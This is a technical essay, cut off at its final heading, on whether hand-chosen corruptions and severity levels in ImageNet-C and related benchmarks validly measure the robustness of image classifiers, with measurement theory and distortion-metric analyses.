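# Validity of hand-chosen perturbations in robustness benchmarks for vision models

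## What does a corruption benchmark measure, and what would make it valid?

A corruption benchmark tests whether an image classifier still recognises what a photograph shows after software has degraded it. An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Much of the research uses the list from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that human annotators sorted into 1,000 categories, some as narrow as a single breed of dog. Researchers train a classifier on one part of the collection, then test it on another part and measure the share of photographs for which its first choice matches the annotators' label. On undistorted photographs, this share is called clean accuracy.

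Cameras outside the laboratory shake, lose focus and look through fog, and a model's accuracy on clean images gives little idea of how it will perform under these conditions. Benchmark designers imitate them with corruptions. A corruption is an algorithm that degrades an image without regard to the model under test and is meant to leave the correct label unchanged. Gaussian blur, for example, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with less weight for those farther away. A wider average produces a stronger blur. Designers usually fix five strengths for each corruption and number them 1 to 5. The number is the severity level, and the list of corresponding settings (for Gaussian blur, five widths) is the parameter schedule.

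Suppose the photograph shows a Norfolk terrier on a lawn. At level 1, the blur removes the texture of the coat. At higher levels the eyes and the edges of the ears disappear, and at level 5 a viewer may see little more than a dog-shaped patch on green. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how far this kind of blur moves everyday photographs from their originals. Their measures included PSNR, which compares pixels on a logarithmic scale, and LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures.

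| Gaussian blur, severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR in decibels (lower = more distorted) | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| LPIPS (higher = more distorted) | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Blur of this kind makes a classifier much less accurate. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports that AlexNet, a network from 2012, mislabelled 43.5% of clean ImageNet photographs and 78.7% of those with Gaussian blur, averaged over the five levels of blur.

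### An average with chosen weights

The same paper introduced ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark in this field, and gave the property it is after a definition. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* and *y* for a photograph and its label from a distribution *D*, and *c* for a corruption from a set *C*. Corruption robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

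This is the model's average accuracy across corruptions, with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs in the real world.

Hendrycks and Dietterich set this against adversarial robustness, which is a worst case:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

In an adversarial test, an attacker looks for the small change δ, within a budget *b*, that does the most damage to a particular classifier, usually repeating the search for each photograph. A corruption benchmark applies the same changes, such as blur, whichever classifier is being tested. A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other, because an average score on corrupted images can hide rare but severe failures, and heavy blur alters a picture by far more than the usual adversarial budget allows.

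The first formula needs frequencies, and Hendrycks and Dietterich report none. They chose 15 types of corruption that they considered common and gave each five levels of severity. They then divided each model's errors by AlexNet's, to allow for some corruptions being harder than others, and averaged the results with equal weight for each type. Using equal weights instead of frequencies can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model classifies 70% of blurred pictures and 40% of foggy ones correctly, while a second classifies 58% of each correctly. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, 58% to 55%. If 90% of the degraded pictures a user has are blurred and the rest are foggy, the first scores higher, 67% to 58%.

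There are still reasons to weight the corruptions equally. A phone and a camera on a ship's mast meet different weather, so no single set of frequencies would suit everyone. A fixed list also stops researchers from reporting only the corruptions on which their method does well, which was one of the reasons Hendrycks and Dietterich gave for building the benchmark. On this view the weights are a convention, and it would be a mistake to treat the resulting average as the accuracy to expect in use.

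The word "robustness" is also ambiguous. The formula above rewards accuracy under corruption, but many readers will take "robust" to describe how little accuracy a network loses when images are corrupted. The published figures imply that ResNet-50 mislabels about 61% of photographs with defocus blur, while AlexNet, a less accurate network, mislabels 82%. But blur raises ResNet-50's error by about 37 percentage points, from 23.9% on clean images, and AlexNet's by 38.5, so the two lose nearly the same amount of accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich noticed this and concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement across the networks they tested.

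### Validity belongs to a claim

Psychologists and political scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology, which they call constructs. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these fields' methods to computer science. Jacobs and Wallach mainly warn against confusing a construct with its operationalisation, the concrete procedure used to measure it. Construct validity is the degree to which that procedure measures what people say it measures. They stress that validity is a matter of degree rather than something a test either has or lacks.

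*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) adopts a four-level account of measurement from the political scientists Adcock and Collier, and locates validity problems in mismatches between the levels. Corruption benchmarks fit this account well. The first level is the loose idea of a model that copes with bad pictures, and the second is the formula for corruption robustness. The third is the instrument, which consists of 15 algorithms with five settings each, and the fourth is the percentages that a given model scores. People choose the algorithms and settings by hand in the step from formula to instrument.

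A benchmark score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach call repeatability "reliability", and illustrate its absence with a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. ImageNet-C is a fixed set of image files, so an unchanged model should get practically the same score every time.

Hand-chosen distortions begin with face validity, which means that someone looks at the fog images, for example, and judges that they look foggy. Jacobs and Wallach compare this to a sniff test, necessary but subjective. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a more critical passage from 1947 by the psychometrician Charles Mosier. He thought that test authors found face validity flattering and could then explain away any statistics that contradicted it.

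Salaudeen and colleagues argue that validity depends on the claim someone bases on a score, so one benchmark can support one claim and fail to support another. They cite Cronbach and Meehl, who introduced construct validity in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Their case study considers three increasingly broad claims about a model tested on ImageNet. The test directly measures whether the model can predict ImageNet's labels, so construct validity is barely relevant to that claim. The claim that the model has learned features useful for other tasks needs evidence from other tasks, and the claim that it has overall visual understanding needs much more. One could order claims about ImageNet-C in the same way, from "this model labels 60% of these distorted files correctly", through "this model copes with blur", to "this model is robust".

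Borsboom and colleagues took a different view in 2004. They argued that validity is a property of the test alone, and that a test is valid if differences in the construct cause differences in the score. How people use the score is a separate question. Salaudeen and colleagues reject this as too narrow for systems whose scores guide decisions. Their position seems more useful for corruption benchmarks, because researchers, engineers and regulators may use the same results to answer different questions. Borsboom's condition still matters, though, because a drop in score caused by unreadable images or wrong labels does not measure robustness under either account.

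### Five requirements

Applied to corruption benchmarks, these general ideas come down to five requirements that somebody can go and check.

A corruption benchmark counts a wrong answer against the model, so the original label must still be correct and recognizable after the distortion. ImageNet's categories include both the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, breeds that differ chiefly in whether the ears fold or stand up. If blur smears the ears, the photograph still shows a Norfolk terrier, but perhaps nobody could tell from the pixels, and the benchmark would count that lost information as a lack of robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", so this is a reasonable concern. The obvious check is to show the distorted pictures to people. In object detection, where a model must also draw a box around each object, the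 distortion can make the label itself wrong. Becker and colleagues point out that an elastic transformation, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture, moves the objects but not the boxes in the answer key. Part of the drop in score then comes from errors in the key.

Severity numbers need a stable meaning. At a minimum, level 4 of a blur should distort more than level 3 on nearly every photograph. Comparing level 3 of blur with level 3 of fog requires a stronger assumption, that the two share a scale, and interpreting the slope of accuracy against severity assumes equal steps between levels. The blur figures above are evidence against equal steps, at least in pixels, since the squared error roughly doubles between levels 1 and 2 but grows by only about a quarter between levels 3 and 4. Becker and colleagues present their measurements as descriptions of distortion, not of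 how hard the pictures are to recognise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a general rule, written for a different kind of study, that validity in one condition does not guarantee equivalent measurement in another, so researchers have to test for equivalence.

Scores have to be comparable across models and papers, but corruptions with the same name can differ. Becker and colleagues put one photograph through two programs called "Gaussian Blur", one from ImageNet-C and one from research on image quality, and found that levels 1 to 5 of the first do not match levels 1 to 5 of the second. The ImageNet-C files are also lightly compressed JPEGs, so a team that regenerates the pictures without compression runs a slightly different test. Comparability also depends on what the models were trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich let researchers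 train on almost anything, but discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did so.

A claim about generalisation requires distortions that are unfamiliar to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how models handle corruptions they have never seen, much as people easily cope with a new Instagram filter. They warned that fitting a model to the test corruptions would make it look more robust than it is, and supplied four extra corruptions, including Gaussian blur, for use during development. Unlike the label or the parameter schedule, familiarity depends on the model as well as the benchmark. A blurred terrier may be new to a network trained on clean photographs but familiar to one whose training data contained thousands of blurred dogs. This familiarity is not a defect if the claim is only that the model handles blur.

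Finally, scores should predict performance on the images people care about in deployment. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists this as predictive criterion validity, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that evaluators should keep it foremost in mind. There is decent evidence of it for plain ImageNet accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues cite work in which models that do well on ImageNet also tend to do well on other image collections and on practical tasks such as identifying wildlife. A corruption benchmark needs its own evidence of this kind, from photographs degraded by real fog or real camera shake.

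Agreement with another synthetic benchmark would be weak evidence that a corruption benchmark is valid. Jacobs and Wallach explain why with the example of COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending and treats arrests as if they were crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that make the same assumption, which would hide their shared fault. Two benchmarks that both generate fog by algorithm could likewise agree because they share a fault.

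### Which use needs which requirement

Ranking models requires comparability above all. If every model gets the same files, the meaning of level 3 matters little, and unreadable pictures will mostly lower all the scores together, which makes the differences smaller and noisier without obviously favouring any model. Familiarity matters more, because a model trained on blur will rise in the table above models that were not, and readers cannot see why from the table. Prediction starts to matter when a buyer uses the ranking to choose a model for a particular job. The weights then matter again too, as the example of the two imaginary models showed.

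An engineer looking for a model's weaknesses needs much less from a benchmark. If she is testing for motion blur, each blurred image must still be recognizable as its labeled class, or she will waste time trying to fix a model when the fault is in the images. Severity levels that are correctly ordered help her find the strength at which failures begin, and the repair is worth making only if blur that strong occurs where her camera is used. She does not need comparison scores, a corruption the model has never seen, or weights for combining results, because she reads the results one corruption at a time.

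Supporting a safety claim is by far the most demanding use of a corruption benchmark. Suppose a company wants to assure a regulator that its classifier will keep working in fog on a particular road. The foggy test images have to be readable, their severity levels have to correspond to real fog densities, and the scores have to predict results on that road. If the assurance covers conditions not on the list, the test corruptions also have to be unfamiliar to the model. The average score may also be the wrong measure, because a model can do well on average across 15 corruptions and fail completely on one. Salaudeen and colleagues advise requiring stronger evidence when a mistaken claim could do more harm, so medical triage calls for independent replication but a puzzle game does not. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in their abstract that ImageNet-C shows which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical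 applications. They may have been right about the order of the models, but a safety claim also requires comparing the benchmark's scores with results on naturally degraded photographs, and none of their experiments does this.

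## How were the transformations and severity levels of the standard benchmarks chosen?

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruption algorithms to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs at five strengths each, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the set. They sorted the algorithms into four families and added one extra to each family for researchers to use while developing a model.

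| Family | Test corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Hendrycks and Dietterich briefly explain how most of the corruptions arise. Dim light can cause Gaussian noise, bit errors can cause impulse noise, and zoom blur appears when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. For the elastic transformation, they describe the effect but name no situation in which a camera would produce it. They call the whole set "frequently encountered in natural images" but cite no count of how often photographs contain these corruptions.

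They wanted many different kinds of corruption so that a method that improved the overall score would probably make the model more robust in general. They wanted several levels because real corruptions vary in intensity, but this doesn't explain why they chose five. Their remark that the levels run from "negligible to pulverizing" accompanies a single picture, of a frog under five strengths of impulse noise. Real corruptions also vary at a fixed intensity, so the algorithms include some randomness where possible. For example, the fog pattern is different in each image.

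The rule against training on the test corruptions became weaker. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), states that a network "should not be trained on any of the 75 corruptions", but it allows training on the four extra corruptions. The 2019 paper repeats the ban where it describes the dataset, but its testing protocol only discourages training on the test corruptions.

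### The settings

Hendrycks and Dietterich do not explain in the paper how they chose the strength of each level. The main text describes each corruption in about a sentence. The seven appendices contain an image of a frog, descriptions of the extra corruptions, tables of errors and accounts of methods that failed to improve robustness. They contain no parameter schedules, no trial with human viewers and no rule for how hard a given level should be.

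The schedules are in the code. YAMLE, a software library by other developers, includes a version of it adapted to images of different sizes. There the schedules are bare lists of five entries, and no comment gives a reason for any of them. Perhaps the designers adjusted the numbers until some sample pictures looked suitably mild or severe, but that is a guess. These are three of the schedules for ImageNet-sized pictures:

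| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Glass blur: blur width in pixels | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Glass blur: swap distance in pixels | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Glass blur: number of passes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Elastic transformation: multiplier, as a multiple of image width | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
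| Elastic transformation: smoothing width, as a multiple of image width | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Elastic transformation: corner shift, as a multiple of image width | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Gaussian noise is the simplest transformation. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1. The algorithm adds a separate random number to each value, drawn from a bell curve with the standard deviation in the table, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. At level 1, a value of 0.5 ends up between 0.42 and 0.58 about two thirds of the time. At level 5, the range is 0.12 to 0.88, and nearly a fifth of such values end up at 0 or 1.

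Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass. The algorithm applies a slight Gaussian blur, swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour within a set distance, repeats the swaps for a set number of passes, and then blurs the result again. The blur width rises at every level, but the number of passes goes 2, 1, 3, 2, 2. From level 1 to level 2, the swap distance increases while the number of passes halves, so someone presumably judged that the combination looked worse.

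The elastic transformation has two stages. The first shifts three corners of a central square by random amounts, up to the limit in the table, and drags the rest of the picture along, so that the photograph leans, stretches or turns. The second gives every pixel its own small random displacement. Smoothing averages these displacements over a neighbourhood, so that nearby pixels move together, and the multiplier then enlarges them. For a multiplier *a* and a smoothing width *s* that is small compared with the picture, the typical displacement in each direction is about

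$$\frac{a}{2\sqrt{3\pi}\,s}$$

On a picture 224 pixels wide, level 1 can move the corners by 22 pixels, but its smoothing is so wide that the second stage only shifts the whole picture by about a pixel. Level 2 can move the corners by 45 pixels and adds broad waves of about 4 pixels. At level 3, the corner shift drops below 5 pixels and the waves become a fine raggedness of about 0.8 pixels, which grows to 1.1 at level 4 and 2 at level 5. The kind of distortion therefore changes between levels 2 and 3, and a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which of those two levels is harder.

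### Where judgement comes in

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019), a smaller benchmark from the same year, documents its choices more fully. It is a corrupted version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Mu and Gilmer started with 31 corruptions from earlier research and trained convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, on various mixtures of them. The results helped them keep 15 that caused different kinds of failure and drop those that duplicated one another. They gave each corruption a single severity level, tuned to expose the networks' weaknesses while leaving the digit readable, and checked readability by "thorough visual inspection".

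MNIST-C still relies heavily on visual judgment, since "thorough" could mean fifty pictures or five thousand. Its corruptions were also picked because convolutional networks fail on them, so they may not represent what is hard for other kinds of model. ImageNet-C, which doesn't explain its choices, doesn't obviously have this problem. But MNIST-C does state a selection rule that critics can dispute.

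A critique of ImageNet-C's choices has to start from its list of corruptions, which includes snow but no rain, except as spatter on the lens in the development set. The list has four kinds of blur but no geometric distortion, which every lens produces to some degree. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, added lens distortion when they adapted ImageNet-C's corruptions to semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in a scene by category, such as road, pedestrian or sky.

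The fog transformation uses the diamond-square algorithm, a method for generating random landscapes. The algorithm repeatedly fills in midpoints between known points and adds smaller and smaller random bumps. The code adds the resulting height map to the photograph as a pattern of brightness, then rescales the sum. Because the algorithm has no information about distance, a dog in the foreground may get more fog than the hills behind it.

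Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with simulated fog, models this and defines each of its three fog levels by an attenuation coefficient per metre. At the highest value, 0.02, about 82% of the light from an object 10 metres away gets through, and about 37% from an object at 50 metres. Researchers can compare this coefficient with outdoor measurements. ImageNet-C's fog has two settings, one for the strength of the pattern and one for how quickly its bumps shrink, and neither corresponds to a quantity that weather stations record. Only the second setting changes from level 3 to level 4, so the fog becomes rougher without getting stronger.

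The designers made frost by blending photographs of real frost into the test image. At level 1, the code keeps the test image at full brightness and adds the frost at 40%. At level 5, it reduces the test image to 60% and adds the frost at 75%. YAMLE's version lists six frost photographs, but its random draw can select only the first five. A model's result on frost therefore depends on the particular windows or lenses in five photographs.

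Kamann and Rother thought the realism of ImageNet-C's transformations "rather lacking". Its Gaussian noise, for instance, is equally strong everywhere in a picture, whereas real cameras produce more noise in dark areas, so they wrote a noise model that does too. They scored networks out of 100 on how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. One network scored 78.6 on clean street scenes, 14.9 with ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise and 50.2 with their own noise. The difference between the two noise scores can't be attributed to realism alone, because the two kinds of noise may have differed in strength.

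In the same experiment, Kamann and Rother counted only the first three severity levels for the noise corruptions. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object and makes classification impractical. Both teams disagreed with the designers' choice of maximum severity, but their decisions don't prove that level 5 is unfair to models. Establishing that would require tests with people.

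The spacing between severity levels follows no single rule. Each level of Gaussian noise is roughly one and a half times as strong as the one before. Brightness rises in equal steps from 0.1 to 0.5. Gaussian blur rises in equal steps to a width of 4 pixels, then jumps to 6. The spacing affects ImageNet-C's summary score, which compares a model's errors with AlexNet's. Bunching the settings near the weak end would move the score towards the ratio of the two models' errors on clean images. For ResNet-50 that ratio is about 55%, which is much better than its actual score of 76.7%.

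Setting severity levels by a uniform rule would still require judgement. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026), a study of models that classify single cells, doubles the blur width at each level, from 0.1 to 1.6. In one of its two tests, the blurred pictures are only 40 pixels wide. If the software samples the blur's bell curve at the centre of each pixel, as is usual, a width of 0.2 gives the nearest neighbour less than a hundred-thousandth of the central pixel's weight. The first two levels would then leave the picture practically unchanged.

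### The case for a fixed list

Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a common dataset would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". If each team chose its own distortions, a team with a method for removing noise could test it on noise, and a later team could pick a noise strength at which its own method happened to do better. Readers would then have trouble comparing the two results.

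A paper that tested only noisy pictures could have missed the failures that Hendrycks and Dietterich found in two methods. The first, stability training, teaches a network to give the same answer for a clean picture and a slightly noisy copy, and its inventors had suggested that it helps with JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich retrained a ResNet-50 with it, trying three strengths of noise and three weights for the stability objective. Every combination did worse than the ordinary network on the full set of 15 corruptions. The second method removes noise from pictures before classifying them. It raised mean corruption error (mCE), a summary score on which AlexNet gets 100% and lower is better, from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because it wiped out fine detail in pictures that had no noise.

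A fixed list also allows comparisons over several years. The authors' repository notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, include a table of methods for making a ResNet-50 more robust, with scores ranging from 76.7% for the ordinary network to 53.6% for the best entry. The authors strongly prefer that researchers download the finished images instead of generating the corruptions themselves, so that everyone runs the same test.

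YAMLE's glass blur uses the same settings as the original but produces different images. The original code goes through the pixels in order and is meant to swap each one with a neighbour. But it overwrites each pixel before saving its colour, so both places end up with the neighbour's colour. YAMLE saves the colours first and, to save time, carries out all the swaps of a pass at once.

Even identical files don't guarantee a fair comparison. According to the paper, one team in the table started with a ResNet-50 that scored 80.6% and lowered its score to 74.3%, an improvement of about 6 points, not the roughly 2 that a reader would infer from the table.

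These are good arguments for fixing a list and publishing it in advance, but they don't justify the particular numbers on it. A schedule based on measurements, or even one chosen at random, would prevent cherry-picking just as well if everybody had to use it. Fixing the list also makes mistakes harder to correct. If somebody now replaced the elastic schedule with one that varied a single kind of distortion, new scores would not be comparable with old ones, so there is a strong incentive to keep the current schedule.

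### From ImageNet to other pictures

Hendrycks and Dietterich made smaller editions of the benchmark themselves. CIFAR-10-C uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet-C uses shrunken photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. The list of corruptions carried over, but most of the schedules did not. YAMLE's code gives these ranges from level 1 to level 5:

| | CIFAR-10-C (32 pixels wide) | Tiny ImageNet-C (64 pixels) | ImageNet-C (224 pixels) |
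|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.04–0.10 | 0.04–0.18 | 0.08–0.38 |
| Gaussian blur, width in pixels | 0.4–1 | 0.5–1.5 | 1–6 |
| Gaussian blur, width as % of image width | 1.3–3.1 | 0.8–2.3 | 0.4–2.7 |
| JPEG quality (lower = more damage) | 80–40 | 65–25 | 25–7 |

The designers plainly weakened the corruptions for the small images in CIFAR-10-C, but not by a constant factor. Relative to image width, the weakest blur in CIFAR-10-C is about three times as wide as the weakest in ImageNet-C, while its strongest blur is only slightly wider than ImageNet-C's strongest. The heaviest JPEG compression in CIFAR-10-C is milder than the lightest in ImageNet-C. "Severity 3" is therefore a different test on each dataset. In their 2018 version, Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that results on 32-pixel images were "not predictive of corruption robustness on larger images". In the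 corresponding paragraph of the 2019 paper, they offer CIFAR-10-C and omit the warning.

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) extended the benchmark to larger pictures. It applied the same 15 corruptions at five levels to the everyday photographs in PASCAL VOC and COCO and the street scenes in Cityscapes. The original code had a separate set of functions for each image size and was often written for square pictures. Michaelis and colleagues rewrote it to accept any shape, added support for greyscale pictures, enlarged the frost photographs where necessary and replaced the motion-blur routine. Their list of changes does not include rescaling the severity settings. YAMLE likewise uses a single set of blur widths for all pictures above 64 pixels, so the blur covers the same number of pixels however large the picture is.

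The effect of this is easy to calculate. Imagine a zebra in a photograph 224 pixels wide, with stripes that repeat every 24 pixels. A Gaussian blur of width σ leaves stripes of period *P* with a fraction

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

of their original contrast. ImageNet-C's level 5 has a width of 6 pixels, so the stripes keep about 29% of their contrast and become faint bands. Now take the same photograph at four times the resolution, 896 pixels wide. The stripes repeat every 96 pixels, and the same 6-pixel blur leaves them with 93% of their contrast. To do as much damage as before, the blur would have to be 24 pixels wide. If software shrinks the large picture to 224 pixels before the network receives it, the blur shrinks too, to 1.5 pixels, which falls between levels 1 and 2.

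Noise weakens in a similar way. Shrinking the picture fourfold by averaging blocks of 16 pixels divides the standard deviation by four, so level 5 noise falls to about 0.1, again between levels 1 and 2, ignoring the cut-off at 0 and 1. But a change in brightness is the same at any size. Enlarging the pictures therefore weakens some corruptions and not others, which changes the balance of the benchmark as well as its overall difficulty.

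Researchers have handled differences in image resolution in several ways. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) resized images from four datasets so that the shorter side was 256 pixels before an experiment, because reducing resolution by a constant factor harms large images less. In the work on single cells, researchers adjusted the blur for the difference in resolution whenever they applied it before shrinking the image. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) used Tiny ImageNet-C for networks that take 64-pixel images, because shrinking the ImageNet-C images might have altered the corruptions.

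Equal image sizes still don't ensure equal strength, because a blur's effect depends on its size relative to the object. A blur that barely affects a bus in the foreground can erase a pedestrian at the far end of the street. Michaelis and colleagues found that one detector kept about 50% of its clean score on the corrupted COCO photographs but only 33% on Cityscapes, where many of the objects are small. Judged by image size alone, the corruptions should have been weaker on Cityscapes, because its pictures are larger.

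## Does a higher severity number mean a stronger distortion and a harder image?

To know how much a setting such as a swap distance of 3 pixels changes an image, readers need a measurement of the difference between the original and distorted images. "More severe" can also mean that a model makes more mistakes, and a larger change to the pixels doesn't always cause more mistakes. For example, dimming a photograph of a terrier to a tenth of its brightness changes most pixel values a lot, but multiplying the new values by ten restores almost the whole picture.

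Distortion strength is the distance between an image and its clean original. Anyone with both images can measure it without knowing what they show. Difficulty is how often a particular model or person gets the answer wrong on the distorted image, so it depends on that model or person and on the task. Readers of a benchmark tend to take its severity levels as a guide to both.

### Three measures of distortion

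A full-reference metric measures how much a distorted picture differs from its clean original. PSNR, short for peak signal-to-noise ratio, works pixel by pixel. If the original has *n* pixel values *x* and the distorted picture has values *y*, all between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2\right)$$

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a lower value means a stronger distortion. At 20 dB the typical error is a tenth of the distance from black to white, and at 10 dB it is almost a third. Each 3 dB drop doubles the squared error.

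SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two pictures:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² is the brightness variance, and σ with both subscripts is the covariance, which is high when the same pattern of light and dark appears in both windows. The constants *C* prevent division by numbers close to zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

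LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the difference between two pictures by comparing their features in a neural network. At several layers, it scales the feature vector at each position to unit length and subtracts one picture's vector from the other's. It then squares the weighted differences, averages them over positions and sums the results across layers. Identical pictures score 0. The developers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. The network has usually been trained to classify images, so LPIPS isn't wholly independent of the kind of model that corruption benchmarks test.

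All three metrics compare two images position by position, so a photograph that has only shifted sideways can score as heavily distorted.

### ImageNet-C's levels on a measured scale

Becker and colleagues measured 19 corruptions, the 15 in ImageNet-C's test and its four extras, at every severity level on photographs from COCO. Their PSNR figures for noise are consistent with a simple calculation. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, ImageNet-C's level 1, should give about 21.9 dB, and they report 22.3. At level 5, the calculation gives 8.4 dB and they report 10.6. The reported figures should be higher than the calculated ones because clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 removes some of the error.

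The SSIM figures are harder to believe. For level 5 noise, 1 minus SSIM is only 0.067, which would mean that the fine structure of the photographs is almost intact. In a fairly busy window, where brightness has a standard deviation of 0.15, noise at 10.6 dB adds about four times the original variance. That alone lowers SSIM to about 0.34, so 1 minus SSIM would be about 0.66, ten times the published figure.

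A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Becker and colleagues also measured a Gaussian blur from another program. At its strongest level, it has a PSNR of 21.3 dB and an LPIPS of 0.49, very similar to the 20.8 dB and 0.54 of ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian blur. But 1 minus SSIM is 0.393 for the other program's blur and 0.032 for ImageNet-C's. The paper doesn't give the window size, constants or range of pixel values used to compute SSIM, so readers can't determine why the figures differ. The argument here therefore relies on PSNR and LPIPS.

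By PSNR, 15 of the 19 corruptions get stronger at every step. The exceptions are glass blur, frost, saturation and elastic transformation. For glass blur, PSNR improves slightly from level 1 to 2 and from level 3 to 4, where the schedule reduces the number of passes. LPIPS still rises at both steps, so the designers may have judged the combined effect correctly.

The frost levels are also in order by LPIPS, but PSNR improves from level 3 to level 4. At that step the code dims the photograph and leaves the frost unchanged, which brings the combined image closer to the original brightness even though less of the photograph remains. The saturation levels are out of order because the schedule reduces colour at levels 1 and 2 and intensifies it from level 3. By both metrics, level 3 is less distorted than level 2, and by LPIPS it is also less distorted than level 1.

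The elastic transformation is the worst case:

| Elastic transformation, severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR in decibels (lower = more distorted) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| LPIPS (higher = more distorted) | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

Level 2 is the strongest distortion by both measures, and level 3 is the mildest. The squared error at level 3 is about a quarter of that at level 2. Even level 5 distorts the image less than level 1 does. This pattern fits the schedule, which switches to a fine raggedness after level 2.

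Level 2 isn't necessarily the hardest for a model. Shifting a photograph of a picket fence sideways until the slats cover the gaps lowers PSNR sharply but leaves the fence perfectly clear. Such displacement probably accounts for much of the measured strength at levels 1 and 2. Because the order of the levels is so uncertain, a graph of accuracy against level would have no clear meaning for this corruption.

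Comparing the same level across corruptions is harder still. These are the figures for level 3:

| Corruption at level 3 | PSNR in decibels | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 9.7 | 0.39 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.51 |
| Elastic transformation | 18.7 | 0.21 |
| Gaussian blur | 22.9 | 0.40 |
| Saturation | 22.9 | 0.08 |
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.29 |

Which of two corruptions distorts an image more can depend on the metric. Gaussian blur and saturation have the same squared error, but blur scores five times as high on LPIPS. Frost has four times the squared error of Gaussian noise but a lower LPIPS. The heaviest JPEG compression is milder than the lightest Gaussian noise by PSNR but stronger by LPIPS. By both metrics, level 3 is a stronger distortion for some corruptions than for others.

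The steps between severity levels within a corruption are also uneven. Spatter's squared error grows about 25-fold from level 1 to level 2, then less than doubles. Fog's PSNR falls by just 0.1 dB from level 3 to level 4, as one would expect, since the schedule changes only the roughness of the fog at that step.

These figures are averages, so the order may not hold for every photograph. They also come from COCO pictures, which are usually larger than the ones in ImageNet-C. The order of the levels should carry over to ImageNet-C better than the exact values.

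Becker and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that a nominal level 3 can be barely measurable in one program and severe in another. Some of their evidence looks like the result of a software fault. In the set of distortions they took from image-quality research, five of the 24 have no measurable effect at any level, and the strongest JPEG compression scores 0.5 dB. An error that large would require almost every pixel to jump from one end of the scale to the other, which JPEG compression doesn't do. The claim may well be right, but the figures for ImageNet-C's own corruptions are better evidence that equal severity numbers don't mean equal strength.

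### What people see

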